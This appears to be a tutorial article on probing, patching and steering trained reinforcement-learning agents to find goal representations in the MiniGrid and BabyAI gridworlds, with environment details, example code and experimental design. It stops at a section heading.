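# Probing Agents' Goal Representations in MiniGrid and BabyAI

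## What it means for an agent to represent a goal

MiniGrid is a family of small simulated worlds, each a grid of cells with walls, doors, keys and balls, in which a computer program moves from cell to cell. BabyAI adds tasks stated in a simple subset of English, such as "go to the red ball". Researchers use both for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Those who study the inside of neural networks also use them to investigate whether a trained program's internal numbers contain information about what it has to reach. The worlds are small enough that researchers know where every object is and can move any of them to see what changes.

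A room with a red ball, a blue key and the instruction "go to the red ball" can illustrate the basic terms. The agent is the program that receives observations of the room and chooses actions (turn left, turn right or step forward). Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what it has observed to an action. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent reaches the ball or runs out of time. During training, the agent receives a reward, a number that is positive when it reaches the ball, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an observation are its activations. If the network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, much of the interest is in the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

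*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the standard way to define an agent's goal in terms of reward. A reward function assigns a number to each experience, and the agent's goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum of those numbers, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. But the reward function is part of the training set-up. The trained network acts without it and may have learned to pursue something else. A goal representation is information in the agent's activations about what to reach, and the agent's choice of action depends on that information.

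### What behaviour leaves open

If the agent walks to the ball, it may be following the instruction, or it may equally be going to anything red or to any ball. The two objects differ in both colour and shape, so all three goals lead to the same object. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this kind of ambiguity on purpose in maze games outside MiniGrid. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of the 102 runs they counted. They trained another agent with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent kept going to the corner.

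Failure is no easier to interpret. An agent that wanders past the ball may have a different goal, or may just be bad at navigating. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" only for a model that has the capabilities the intended goal requires but whose behavior is consistent with a different goal. If the model lacks those capabilities, the paper calls it a capability generalization failure. Applying this distinction requires knowing what the agent can do, and Shah and colleagues concede that "capability" is itself hard to define for a neural network.

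Observing more of an agent's behaviour helps only up to a point. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what the past behaviour of a competent agent that maximises a known quantity implies about its choices in a changed environment. In their example, a medical system picks one of two treatments, and two different internal models of the disease fit everything an observer has seen so far. When a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure fixed, the system would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it has. They prove exactly when past behaviour can rule out a choice, and in this example it rules out neither treatment. The observer here already knows the agent's goal. If the goal were unknown too, even more explanations would fit the same behaviour.

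An agent's behaviour can still reveal its goal in principle if an observer can redesign the environment and makes strong assumptions, such as optimal play and perfect generalisation, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Gridworlds are easy to redesign. If the instruction is "go to the red ball", adding a red key and a blue ball means that "go to anything red" and "go to any ball" no longer predict the same behaviour as the instruction. But real agents make mistakes, so these assumptions may not hold, which is the main reason to examine an agent's internals as well.

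### Five things the phrase can mean

Looking inside requires knowing what to look for, and "goal representation" covers at least five different things. In the room they are:

- the content of the instruction: go to, red, ball;
- the location of the target, the target being the object or square the agent must reach or handle in the current episode;
- the distance to the target, say four steps;
- the current subgoal, such as getting round the key if the key is in the way;
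- the planned actions, say left, forward, forward.

An agent could encode the content of the instruction without encoding where the ball is. This is normal under partial observability, when the agent sees only part of the grid at each step and the ball has not yet come into view. An agent can also encode a goal's location without receiving an instruction. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a cheese-seeking network from Langosco and colleagues' line of work, which never receives an instruction. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, and eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese.

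In BabyAI, an agent's activations may encode the location of every object, including the red ball it was told to reach, without marking the ball as the target. A signal would count as encoding the *target's* location if it switched from the ball's cell to the key's when the instruction changed to "go to the blue key".

Distance carries less information than location, since a ball four steps to the left and a ball four steps to the right are equally far away. A network can also learn distance as a by-product of predicting future reward, which many training methods have it do through a second output called the critic. If reward comes only at the target, that prediction should rise as the agent gets closer. The agent need not use this distance information to choose its actions. In one of their games, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the actor, the part that selects actions,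 had learned different stand-ins for the intended goal.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained six-layer transformers on recorded behaviour in a gridworld whose tasks consist of several subgoals. The recordings did not label the subgoals, but a simple classifier could read the current one from the residual stream, and its accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% near the middle of the network. An agent could represent its current subgoal in this way without yet representing what comes after it.

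Planned actions are the hardest of the five to define because they have not happened yet. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a workable definition for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. For every square, they asked whether the agent would step onto it later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it would do so next. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The right answer is known only once the episode is over, so a classifier that predicts it midway is using information about the agent's future. But a plan need not involve a target. If the ball were always two cells ahead, the agent could reach it with a memorised "forward, forward".

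The five also differ in whether they resemble beliefs or desires. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, likens an AI system's goals to desires and its models of the world to beliefs, and stresses that the two play very different roles in explaining action. By that division, location and distance belong with beliefs, while the content of the instruction and the subgoal are closer to desires, provided the agent acts on them. So a researcher who recovers the ball's location has found something the agent may know, but has not yet identified the agent's goal.

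An agent might also succeed without any lasting goal state. For example, a network without memory could follow a fixed rule: turn left if there is red on the left, step forward if there is red ahead, and otherwise turn right. In an open room it will reach a red ball, but if the ball is hidden halfway through, the network keeps no record of it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Use and usability* that behaviour that responds only to current sensory input may be explicable without representation playing an important part. Such reactive agents are common. Those of Langosco and colleagues were feedforward networks, which carry nothing over from one step to the next. The cheese-tracking channels show that such a network can still compute the target's location, but it has to do so afresh at every step. If the instruction comes with each observation, the agent does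 not need to store that either.

### Reading activations with a probe

The "simple classifier" of the last few paragraphs is a probe: a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. Write *h* for the vector of activations at one point in the network, and suppose the question has *K* possible answers. For "which object is the target?" in the example room, *K* is 2. A linear probe computes

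*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* is a matrix with one row of weights per answer, *b* is a vector of *K* offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores *z* into probabilities that add up to 1, by the rule softmax(*z*)ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one hidden layer in between:

*p* = softmax(*W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂)

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. To train either kind of probe, the researcher runs the agent through many episodes, saves *h* at each step, and labels it with the right answer from the simulator. Training changes only the probe's weights. The probe's accuracy is the share of cases not used in training for which the answer it rates most probable is correct.

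A probe's accuracy measures how well that type of probe can extract a particular fact from particular activations on a particular dataset. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains how the result depends on each of these, and notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the fact, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Belinkov gives the example of an accuracy of 87.8%, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison, such as the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network.

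Linear and MLP probes test slightly different things. Baker and colleagues treat linear decodability as a common stand-in for a usable format, because if a single weighted sum recovers a fact, a later layer could plausibly read it in one step. An MLP can find information that a linear probe would miss, but it also has more capacity to memorise its training data or compute the answer itself. Researchers disagree about which is better. Belinkov reports an argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present, but also evidence that high accuracy from nonlinear probes may reflect memorisation. Bush and colleagues' smallest probes had only 160 weights, which leaves little room for memorisation. With either type, a poor score doesn't show that a fact is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

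### Decodable, used, and working as a goal

Claims that an agent represents a target, such as the red ball, come in three strengths. The weakest is that information about the target can be decoded from the agent's activations, and a good probe result supports only this claim. A stronger claim is that the agent uses the information, so that altering it changes the agent's actions. The strongest is that the information works as a goal across situations, which means it keeps directing the agent towards the target when the layout, the route or the agent's knowledge changes.

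Researchers have to intervene on a network's activations to establish that it uses a property, because probes can decode properties that the network doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments that erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations. Probes could read these properties well, but erasing them did not necessarily hurt the model's performance on its original task much. Networks may even encode properties that were no help in their training task. Arghal and colleagues found a similar result in a language model navigating MiniGrid, where probes could roughly locate the target but editing any one tested layer did not change the action.

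Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. The researcher starts with a counterfactual pair, two episodes that differ in one chosen fact, such as the same room with the instruction "go to the red ball" in one and "go to the blue key" in the other. *PatchLens* (2026) describes three forward passes, each a run of the network from input to output. One pass uses the key instruction, and the researcher saves its activations. Another uses the ball instruction and shows the normal behaviour. The last uses the ball instruction again, but the researcher overwrites the activations at one place with those saved from the key run. If the agent turns towards the key, those activations were sufficient to switch the behaviour in that setting. They may not be necessary, because another part of the network can hold a spare copy, so *How to use and interpret activation patching*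 (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats sufficiency and necessity as separate experiments. It also warns that a patch tests only what differs between the two inputs, which here excludes the shared words "go to", and only for the range of inputs tried. Mini and colleagues patched their eleven cheese channels in 200 mazes. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at a fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The channels thus mostly encode the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

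In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction *v* to the activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and the rest of the network runs from there. This needs no second episode at the moment of intervention. In 2023, Mini and colleagues reported a cruder edit, in which they set one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value, at the position in its channel that corresponded to a chosen place in the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the cheese, but control was partial. In 13 × 13 mazes, the agent's average per-step probability of following the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of finding cheese that the edits did not change. Bush and colleagues later used probes to decode a Sokoban agent's plans, and could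 steer the agent by altering those plans.

Both methods can mislead. An edit that scrambles the network will also change the action, so *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that an edit change the targeted information and leave the rest intact, and compares it with random and wrong-target edits. With agents, one changed action also changes everything the agent sees afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language models playing games with each other, therefore lets play continue after the edit instead of stopping at one altered choice. The same precaution applies in a gridworld, because a single left turn is poor evidence that the agent has a new destination.

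Some philosophers also require that a state can be wrong before they call it a representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation as joint criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces these criteria to a 2023 paper by Harding and argues that the third is superfluous as a test, because error by itself explains nothing. The dispute has little practical effect in gridworlds, because a successful patch produces a misrepresentation anyway. For example, the activations encode the ball as being on the left when it is on the right, and the agent walks left.

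Even a clean intervention leaves the strongest claim open. Abel and Ho describe goals as steering behaviour rationally and combining flexibly with new knowledge, though they do not offer this as a strict definition. The classic animal test is reward devaluation. A rat learns to run to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old spot after minimal retraining, that is evidence of a goal; if it keeps going there, that is evidence of a habit. In the example room, the equivalent test would block the direct path, move the ball, or swap the instruction, then check that the same internal signal follows the change and that the agent's route follows the signal.

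Mini and colleagues' network only partly passes such a test. Its channels tracked the cheese wherever it was, and editing them redirected the agent, so the information was both decodable and used. But when the cheese was far from the corner where it had always been in training, the agent often ignored it, and it also often ignored activations patched in from mazes with distant cheese. The channels seem to encode where the cheese is, but whether the agent goes there seems to depend on something else in the network.

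## How MiniGrid and BabyAI work

Mini and colleagues could run these tests because they could put the cheese wherever they liked. This is easy in MiniGrid, where moving a target takes one line of code.

### Origins and current versions

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, wrote MiniGrid, at first mainly for graduate students. They called it gym-minigrid, after OpenAI Gym, a standard interface through which a learning program sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built the instruction-following tasks in *BabyAI* on it. They wanted to measure how many examples an agent needs to learn a simple language, hoping that people could one day teach agents directly. This required training many agents, so speed mattered, and MiniGrid could run at over 3,000 frames per second on a laptop.

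*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe MiniGrid's design, and it also presented a similar 3D library. By then the Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source software for reinforcement learning, had taken over MiniGrid. According to the foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), the package's name changed from gym-minigrid to minigrid in September 2022. The BabyAI levels were added that November and the BabyAI bot in January 2024, so installing MiniGrid now also installs BabyAI. Version 3.1.0, from May 2026, mainly adds support for newer versions of Python.

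Results can depend on the version of MiniGrid used. Until a release in March 2023, the "6×6" DoorKey environment, a common one, was actually 5×5, and the Go To Object task sometimes checked incorrectly whether the agent was next to its target. The documentation also gave the wrong reward. Two papers that name the same environment may therefore have used slightly different tasks.

Other developers have rewritten the environments to run faster. EnvPool's *Minigrid* documentation describes a C++ version of the original Python code that covers all 81 MiniGrid and 96 BabyAI environments in version 3.0.0. It runs many copies in parallel and reports the agent's position in the full grid at each step, which is useful for labelling probe data. EnvPool's developers test it against the original, but it generates random numbers differently, so the same seed (the number that starts a random sequence)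 can give different obstacle movements. NAVIX and XLand-MiniGrid use JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor. NAVIX re-creates MiniGrid's own environments, while XLand-MiniGrid generates new tasks with varying rules.

### The grid and the actions

A MiniGrid world is a rectangle of cells, each empty or holding one object. The objects include walls, doors, keys, balls, boxes, lava and goal squares, and they come in six colours: red, green, blue, purple, yellow and grey. Walls are grey and goal squares are green by default. The agent appears on screen as a triangle pointing in one of four directions. In most environments, once an episode has begun, the same action in the same state always has the same result.

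The agent has seven actions:

- turn left;
- turn right;
- move forward;
- pick up an object;
- drop the object it is carrying;
- toggle, which opens or closes a door;
- done.

The agent can pick up or toggle only an object in the cell directly ahead. It must be carrying a key of the same colour to unlock a door. It cannot step sideways or backwards, so it must turn twice before stepping towards a ball directly behind it.

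Many tasks ignore some of these actions, and "done" usually has no effect. The Farama Foundation's *Go To Object* is an exception. According to its 2023 documentation, the agent earns a reward only if it performs "done" next to the correct object.

### What the agent sees

At each step the agent receives its direction, the text of its mission, and an "image". The image is symbolic and gives each visible cell's object type, colour and state as three integers instead of pixels. By default it covers a 7 × 7 square of cells in the direction the agent is facing, including the agent's own cell, so it contains 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 integers. The square turns with the agent, so a stationary ball changes position in the image when the agent turns. The agent cannot see through walls or closed doors.

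The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* gives the codes:

| Integer | Meaning of each value |
|---|---|
| Type | 0 unseen, 1 empty, 2 wall, 3 floor, 4 door, 5 key, 6 ball, 7 box, 8 goal, 9 lava, 10 agent |
| Colour | 0 red, 1 green, 2 blue, 3 purple, 4 yellow, 5 grey |
| State | 0 open, 1 closed, 2 locked |

Suppose the agent is facing a wall two cells away, with a locked blue door in it. In the row between them are a red ball on the left and a blue key on the right. The six cells in front of the agent would have these codes:

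| | Left | Straight ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells away | grey wall (2, 5, 0) | locked blue door (4, 2, 2) | grey wall (2, 5, 0) |
| One cell away | red ball (6, 0, 0) | empty cell (1, 0, 0) | blue key (5, 2, 0) |

Every cell behind the wall is encoded as (0, 0, 0), which means unseen. The state value matters only for doors and is 0 for other objects. Red is also coded as 0, so the empty cell and the red ball have the same colour value, and a network needs the type to tell them apart.

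The integers, such as 4 for yellow and 2 for blue, are labels rather than quantities. Some researchers therefore convert them to a one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own slot containing a 1 or a 0. The converter in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* uses 20 slots per cell, with 11 for type, 6 for colour and 3 for state. A wall gets a 1 in the slots for "wall", "grey" and "open", because its state is 0, which is also the code for "open".

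The array doesn't mark the ball or the key as the target, so if the mission is "go to the red ball", the agent has to combine the text with the array to identify the target. MiniGrid's goal squares, however, have their own type code, so an agent can recognise one without reading the mission. In either case, a probe could find the object in the raw array whenever it is in view, so finding it in the agent's activations is weak evidence of a goal representation.

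The same source code contains wrappers, which change what the agent receives. One shows the agent the whole grid, with its own cell marked by type 10 and its direction stored in the state slot. Others supply pixels or change the 7 × 7 view to another odd size. These choices change the task considerably, because an agent with the default view may have to remember where the ball was, while one that sees the whole grid does not.

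### The reward

The agent normally receives a reward only when it completes its mission:

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

An agent that runs out of time gets 0. The sample environment in the Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* has a step limit of four times the square of the grid's width, which is 256 steps for an 8 × 8 grid. An agent that finishes in 20 steps receives 1 − 0.9 × 20/256, or about 0.93. One that takes 128 steps receives 0.55, and one that succeeds on the last step receives 0.1. Any success earns more than a failure, and faster successes earn more than slower ones, which gives the agent a reason to take short routes.

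### What changes between episodes

What an experiment can show about goals depends on what changes between episodes. Empty is a bare room with a green goal square that is always in the bottom right corner. The agent starts from the same place each time, except in versions with "Random" in their names. An agent can solve Empty by learning to go to that corner, and it would behave the same way if it had learned to look for the green square.

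In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door in a dividing wall and go through to the goal square. The wall, door, key and agent start in varying positions, but the goal square is always in the bottom right corner. The environment is therefore better suited to studying subgoals, such as fetching the key, than how an agent represents the location of its final target.

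The Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms* connects four rooms through gaps in their walls and places both the agent and the goal square at random. Always going to the same corner therefore fails. The goal square is often out of view at the start, so the agent has to search for it.

In the Farama Foundation's *Memory*, the target depends on an object the agent saw earlier. The agent sees a key or a ball in its starting room, walks down a hallway and must choose the matching object at a fork. The object and the side where its match appears vary, and the "Random" versions also vary the hallway's length. Reaching the wrong object ends the episode without a reward.

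Objects in the other environments don't move on their own, but the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* adds balls that move around an empty room during the episode. The agent can only turn and move forward, and must reach a goal square in a fixed corner without hitting anything. A collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. Changes in the agent's route are hard to interpret because it may be avoiding a ball while still heading for the same square.

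### BabyAI's language

MiniGrid's own missions are mostly fixed sentences or simple templates. BabyAI builds its instructions from a grammar that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call Baby Language. Here it is with simplified names, where a vertical bar separates alternatives:

```
Sentence → Part | Part, then Part | Part after you Part
Part     → Clause | Clause and Clause
Clause   → go to Object | pick up Movable | open Door
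         | put Movable next to Object
Object   → Door | Movable
Door     → Article Colour "door" Location
Movable  → Article Colour ("ball" | "box" | "key") Location
Article  → the | a
Colour   → (nothing) | red | green | blue | purple | yellow | grey
Location → (nothing) | on your left | on your right
         | in front of you | behind you
```

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues put the number of possible instructions at 2.48 × 10¹⁹, and the grammar shows where this number comes from. A description has 2 possible articles, 7 options for colour (counting none) and 5 for location (counting none), so each type of object has 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions. That makes 70 for doors, 210 for the three movable types and 280 altogether. The rest follows:

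- clauses: 280 "go to" + 210 "pick up" + 70 "open" + (210 × 280) "put" = 59,360;
- parts: 59,360 + 59,360² ≈ 3.52 × 10⁹;
- sentences: *P* + 2*P*² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹, where *P* is the number of parts.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to join the parts of an instruction, "then" and "after you". "Open the door, then go to the ball" means the same as "go to the ball after you open the door", so there are far fewer distinct goals than sentences. Researchers can use such pairs to check whether an agent's activations depend on an instruction's meaning or only on its wording.

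Consider the instruction "go to the ball behind you and open a green door after you put the blue key next to a box". It breaks down as follows:

1. Split it at "after you". The agent must do the part on the right, putting the key next to a box, before the part on the left.
2. Split the left part at "and". This gives two clauses, "go to the ball behind you" and "open a green door", which the agent may complete in either order.
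3. Separate each verb from its descriptions. "Put" has two: a blue key, and a box of any colour. "Go to" has a ball of any colour behind the agent, and "open" has a green door.
4. Find the objects in the grid that fit. Any green door will do. The software works out "behind you" from where the agent starts, so the ball remains the target after the agent turns round to face it.

The instruction leaves out many subgoals, which the agent has to work out for itself. If the green door is locked, the agent has to find a green key first, and if a box is blocking its way, it has to move the box.

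BabyAI also includes a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent's actions have fulfilled the instruction. It accepts any object that fits the description and requires a particular order only when the instruction specifies one. This defines success exactly, but only in terms of what the agent achieves. An agent told to "go to a red door" succeeds if it reaches any red door, even if it was looking for the nearest door of any colour.

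### The nineteen levels

A BabyAI level is a distribution of missions, each combining an instruction with a starting layout. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues designed 19 levels around 13 skills, such as ignoring irrelevant objects, navigating a maze and understanding "pick up". Single-room levels use a 6 × 6 room, and the larger ones use a 3 × 3 maze of such rooms. The package now registers 96 BabyAI environments, many of them variants of the same level with different sizes or numbers of objects.

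The table lists eight of the original levels. The last two columns show the average length of the bot's demonstrations and the success rate of agents that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained in 2018 on a million demonstrations per level.

| Level | What the agent must handle | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | A room with only one object | 5.2 | 100% |
| GoToRedBall | A red ball among other objects | 5.4 | 100% |
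| GoToLocal | Any named object among others | 5.0 | 99.8% |
| PickupLoc | Picking up objects described by location | 6.1 | 99.4% |
| GoTo | Named objects in a nine-room maze | 56.8 | 99.4% |
| GoToSeq | Several "go to" commands in one instruction | 72.7 | 95.4% |
| GoToImpUnlock | Locked doors that the instruction does not mention | 110 | 87.2% |
| BossLevel | All 13 skills | 84.3 | 77% |

Only some of these levels require the agent to understand its instruction. In the Farama Foundation's *Go To Obj*, the room has no distractors, so an agent can ignore the text and walk to the only object. In GoToRedBall, the target is always a red ball, so an agent that has learned to look for red balls can also ignore the text. GoToLocal is the simplest level in the table where the instruction determines which of several objects is the target. It is therefore a better starting point for studying how an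 agent represents the content of an instruction, since an agent can succeed on the two easier levels without representing that content at all.

Training an agent takes a lot of data. To reach 99% success on GoToLocal, the 2018 agents needed between 148,500 and 193,200 demonstrations, or 903,000 to 1,114,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. On GoToRedBallGrey, where every distracting object is a grey box, they needed only 8,430 to 12,430 demonstrations.

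### The bot that produces demonstrations

The demonstrations come from a scripted program called the bot. It receives each instruction already broken into its parts, so it does not have to parse English. It keeps a record of which cells it has seen and uses only information it could have gathered on the way, so it has to explore.

The bot keeps its subgoals in a stack, a list in which it always works on the top item. It has six kinds of subgoal: open a door, close a door, pick up an object, drop an object, go next to something, and explore. Suppose the instruction is "go to the red ball" and the ball is behind a locked blue door. The bot starts with the subgoal of going next to the red ball. It has not seen the ball, so it puts "explore" on top. When it needs to go through the locked door, it adds subgoals for finding and picking up the blue key and opening the door. It removes each subgoal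 once it is finished and returns to the one below, until it is again going to the ball. It chooses its moves by searching for the shortest path.

A researcher can read the bot's current subgoal directly from its stack. An agent that learns by imitating the bot receives only the observations and actions, and may learn to produce the same actions without any equivalent of the stack. Researchers can use the stack to label data for a probe, but the probe then tests whether the agent's activations contain the *bot's* subgoals, and the agent may divide up the task differently.

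The choice of teacher also affects how many demonstrations an agent needs. On GoToRedBallGrey, agents needed only 1,530 to 2,110 demonstrations from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, about a fifth of what they needed from the bot. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues suggest that this is because that teacher had the same network design as the learner. Researchers who don't want to generate their own data can download Younis's *optimal v0*, a dataset of recordings of the bot on the GoTo level.

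### Fixing or randomising the target

The following code, adapted from the Farama Foundation's tutorial, defines a small room in which the researcher either chooses the goal square's cell or has it chosen at random.

```python
from minigrid.minigrid_env import MiniGridEnv
from minigrid.core.world_object import Goal
from minigrid.core.mission import MissionSpace
from minigrid.core.grid import Grid

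class OneTarget(MiniGridEnv):
    def __init__(self, target_pos=None, size=8, **kwargs):
        self.target_pos = target_pos
        super().__init__(
            mission_space=MissionSpace(mission_func=self._gen_mission),
            grid_size=size, max_steps=4 * size**2, **kwargs)

    @staticmethod
    def _gen_mission():
        return "get to the green goal square"

    def _gen_grid(self, width, height):
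        self.grid = Grid(width, height)
        self.grid.wall_rect(0, 0, width, height)
        self.agent_pos, self.agent_dir = (1, 1), 0    # same start each time
        if self.target_pos is None:
            self.place_obj(Goal())                    # random free cell
        else:
            self.put_obj(Goal(), *self.target_pos)    # chosen cell
        self.mission = self._gen_mission()

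random_target = OneTarget()
target_a = OneTarget(target_pos=(4, 2))
target_b = OneTarget(target_pos=(2, 4))
```

Positions are (column, row), counted from 0 at the top left. The environments `target_a` and `target_b` form a counterfactual pair because they differ only in the location of the goal square. In both, the agent starts at (1, 1) facing right and can reach the goal in five actions. If the distances differed, a signal that separated the two episodes might encode distance instead of location.

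Using the same seed does not always keep everything else the same, because placing an object at random uses up numbers from the random sequence, while placing it by hand does not. If the code above chose the agent's start at random after placing the target, `random_target` and `target_a` could give the agent different starts even with the same seed. Setting every position explicitly is safer.

MiniGrid's `ReseedWrapper` cycles through a fixed list of seeds, so a researcher can train an agent on some layouts and test it on others. `DirectionObsWrapper` adds the direction to the goal square to the agent's observation, but it looks up the goal's position only at the first reset. If the goal moves between episodes, the agent still receives the direction to the goal's original position.

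In BabyAI, the researcher can also swap the instruction, for example from "go to the red ball" to "go to the blue key", which changes the target without changing the first image. The verifier has its own copy of the instruction, and unless the researcher replaces that too, it will keep checking the original. The episode will then end with a reward if the agent reaches the red ball, but continue with no reward if it reaches the blue key. This distorts the recorded score and episode length, and if training continues, it will reward the agent for going to the wrong object.

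## Designing a fair test for a goal representation

A researcher can swap the instruction to create two episodes with the same first image but different targets. These comparisons are central to a fair test, because a probe is most likely to mislead when two facts always change together.

### What the environments offer

The simulator stores the contents of every cell, including cells the agent can't see, so the labels for a probe are exact.

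Each new seed generates a new episode, but in a small room different seeds can produce the same start. With one ball, one key and an agent facing in any of four directions, a 6 × 6 room has 36 × 35 × 34 × 4 = 171,360 possible starts. A million random episodes would cover nearly all of them, so researchers who want unfamiliar test cases have to set some starts aside.

The best action is also easy to compute. If the two objects stay put, the agent can be in at most 34 × 4 = 136 states, and a shortest-path search covers them almost instantly. *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (Spilsbury and Ilin, 2022) used the BabyAI bot to record 10,000 episodes for each of the 36 instructions in GoToLocal. The equal counts kept common instructions from dominating the results.

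Finally, researchers can build counterfactual pairs. Arghal and colleagues made 100 pairs of grids with two equally short routes to the goal. One grid in each pair had a useless key on one of the routes, and the other had no key. Any consistent difference in the agent's route must then come from the key.

### A two-by-two design

Suppose the agent is in an open room with a red ball and a blue key, both three cells ahead. One is two cells to the left and the other two cells to the right. The researcher varies which object is on which side, and which one the instruction names. The target's side is then:

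| | "Go to the red ball" | "Go to the blue key" |
|---|---|---|
| Ball left, key right | left | right |
| Key left, ball right | right | left |

If every instruction names the ball, the ball's position and the target's position are the same label. A probe trained to find the target would then do just as well if the activations encoded only the ball's position. If half the instructions name the ball and half name the other object, a probe that tracks only the ball is right about the target half the time, no better than guessing. This balance matters because the same probe would score 90% if 90% of the instructions named the ball.

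This design also makes a linear probe more informative. Suppose the agent's activations contain the layout and the instruction side by side, without combining them. The probe's score for "left" is then a sum, *f*(layout) + *g*(instruction), and the probe answers "left" when the sum is positive. Call the layouts in the table's two rows A and B. To be right in all four cases, the probe needs:

- *f*(A) + *g*(ball) > 0 and *f*(B) + *g*(key) > 0;
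- *f*(A) + *g*(key) < 0 and *f*(B) + *g*(ball) < 0.

Adding the two sums on either line gives the same total, which can't be both positive and negative. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. If a linear probe does better than that, the network must already have combined the layout with the instruction. An MLP probe could combine them itself, so its success would be much weaker evidence that the agent's network had done so.

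### The target is already in the input

The main problem is that MiniGrid's symbolic observation already includes any visible target, so a probe that finds the target may only be detecting a copy of the input passed through the network.

The observation baseline tests for this by training the same probe on the raw input. For a question about the target, this input has to include the instruction as well as the image. Bush and colleagues used this baseline in Sokoban to check that their probes were reading plans from the agent's activations and not computing them from the board. They trained both kinds of probe on single squares and on 3 × 3 patches. The probes trained on activations did far better overall. The larger patch barely helped them, but it helped the baseline probes a lot. This suggests that the agent's activations for each square already contained information from the surrounding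 squares, which the baseline probes could get only from the larger patch.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because the baseline probes had fewer weights. The raw observation had 7 numbers per square, while each layer of the agent had 32 activations per square. A larger baseline probe can show whether a gap in performance comes from the agent or from the probe's size.

The choice of score matters too. If a probe has to say whether each cell of a 6 × 6 room contains the target, it can answer "no" every time and be right for 35 of the 36 cells, or 97%. Bush and colleagues had a similar problem, because their agent never stepped on most squares. They used macro F1, which calculates a score for each possible answer and then averages them. The score for one answer is

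F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the probe's uses of that answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. The probe that always answers "no" gets 0.99 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so its macro F1 is only 0.49.

With a simple probe, a large lead over the observation baseline can show that the agent has put information into a form that is easier to use. It does not show that the activations contain more information than the input, because an agent can't know more about a room than its observations and actions have revealed. With a powerful enough probe and the full history, the baseline could match any probe trained on activations. A tie isn't evidence against a goal representation, since a visible ball may be easy to read from both the observations and the activations.

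The baseline is more useful when the target is out of view. If the agent can currently see 20 of the room's 36 cells and the ball is in none of them, a probe trained on the current observation can only guess among the other 16, and will be right about 6% of the time. If a probe trained on the agent's activations scores higher, the agent has remembered something. A second baseline that also receives the earlier observations can test whether the ball is easier to locate from the agent's memory than from the observations themselves.

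The random-weights baseline tests whether training the agent made any difference. The researcher makes an untrained copy of the network, feeds it observations recorded from the trained agent, and trains the same probe on its activations. The researcher uses recordings because an untrained agent would wander and see different things.

This baseline is particularly important in the two-by-two design because even random layers can mix the layout with the instruction. With enough units, a linear probe may extract the target's side from that mixture and pass the 75% limit even though the network has learned nothing. If the probe does much better on the trained agent than on several untrained copies, the difference is due to training.

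### Probes that memorise

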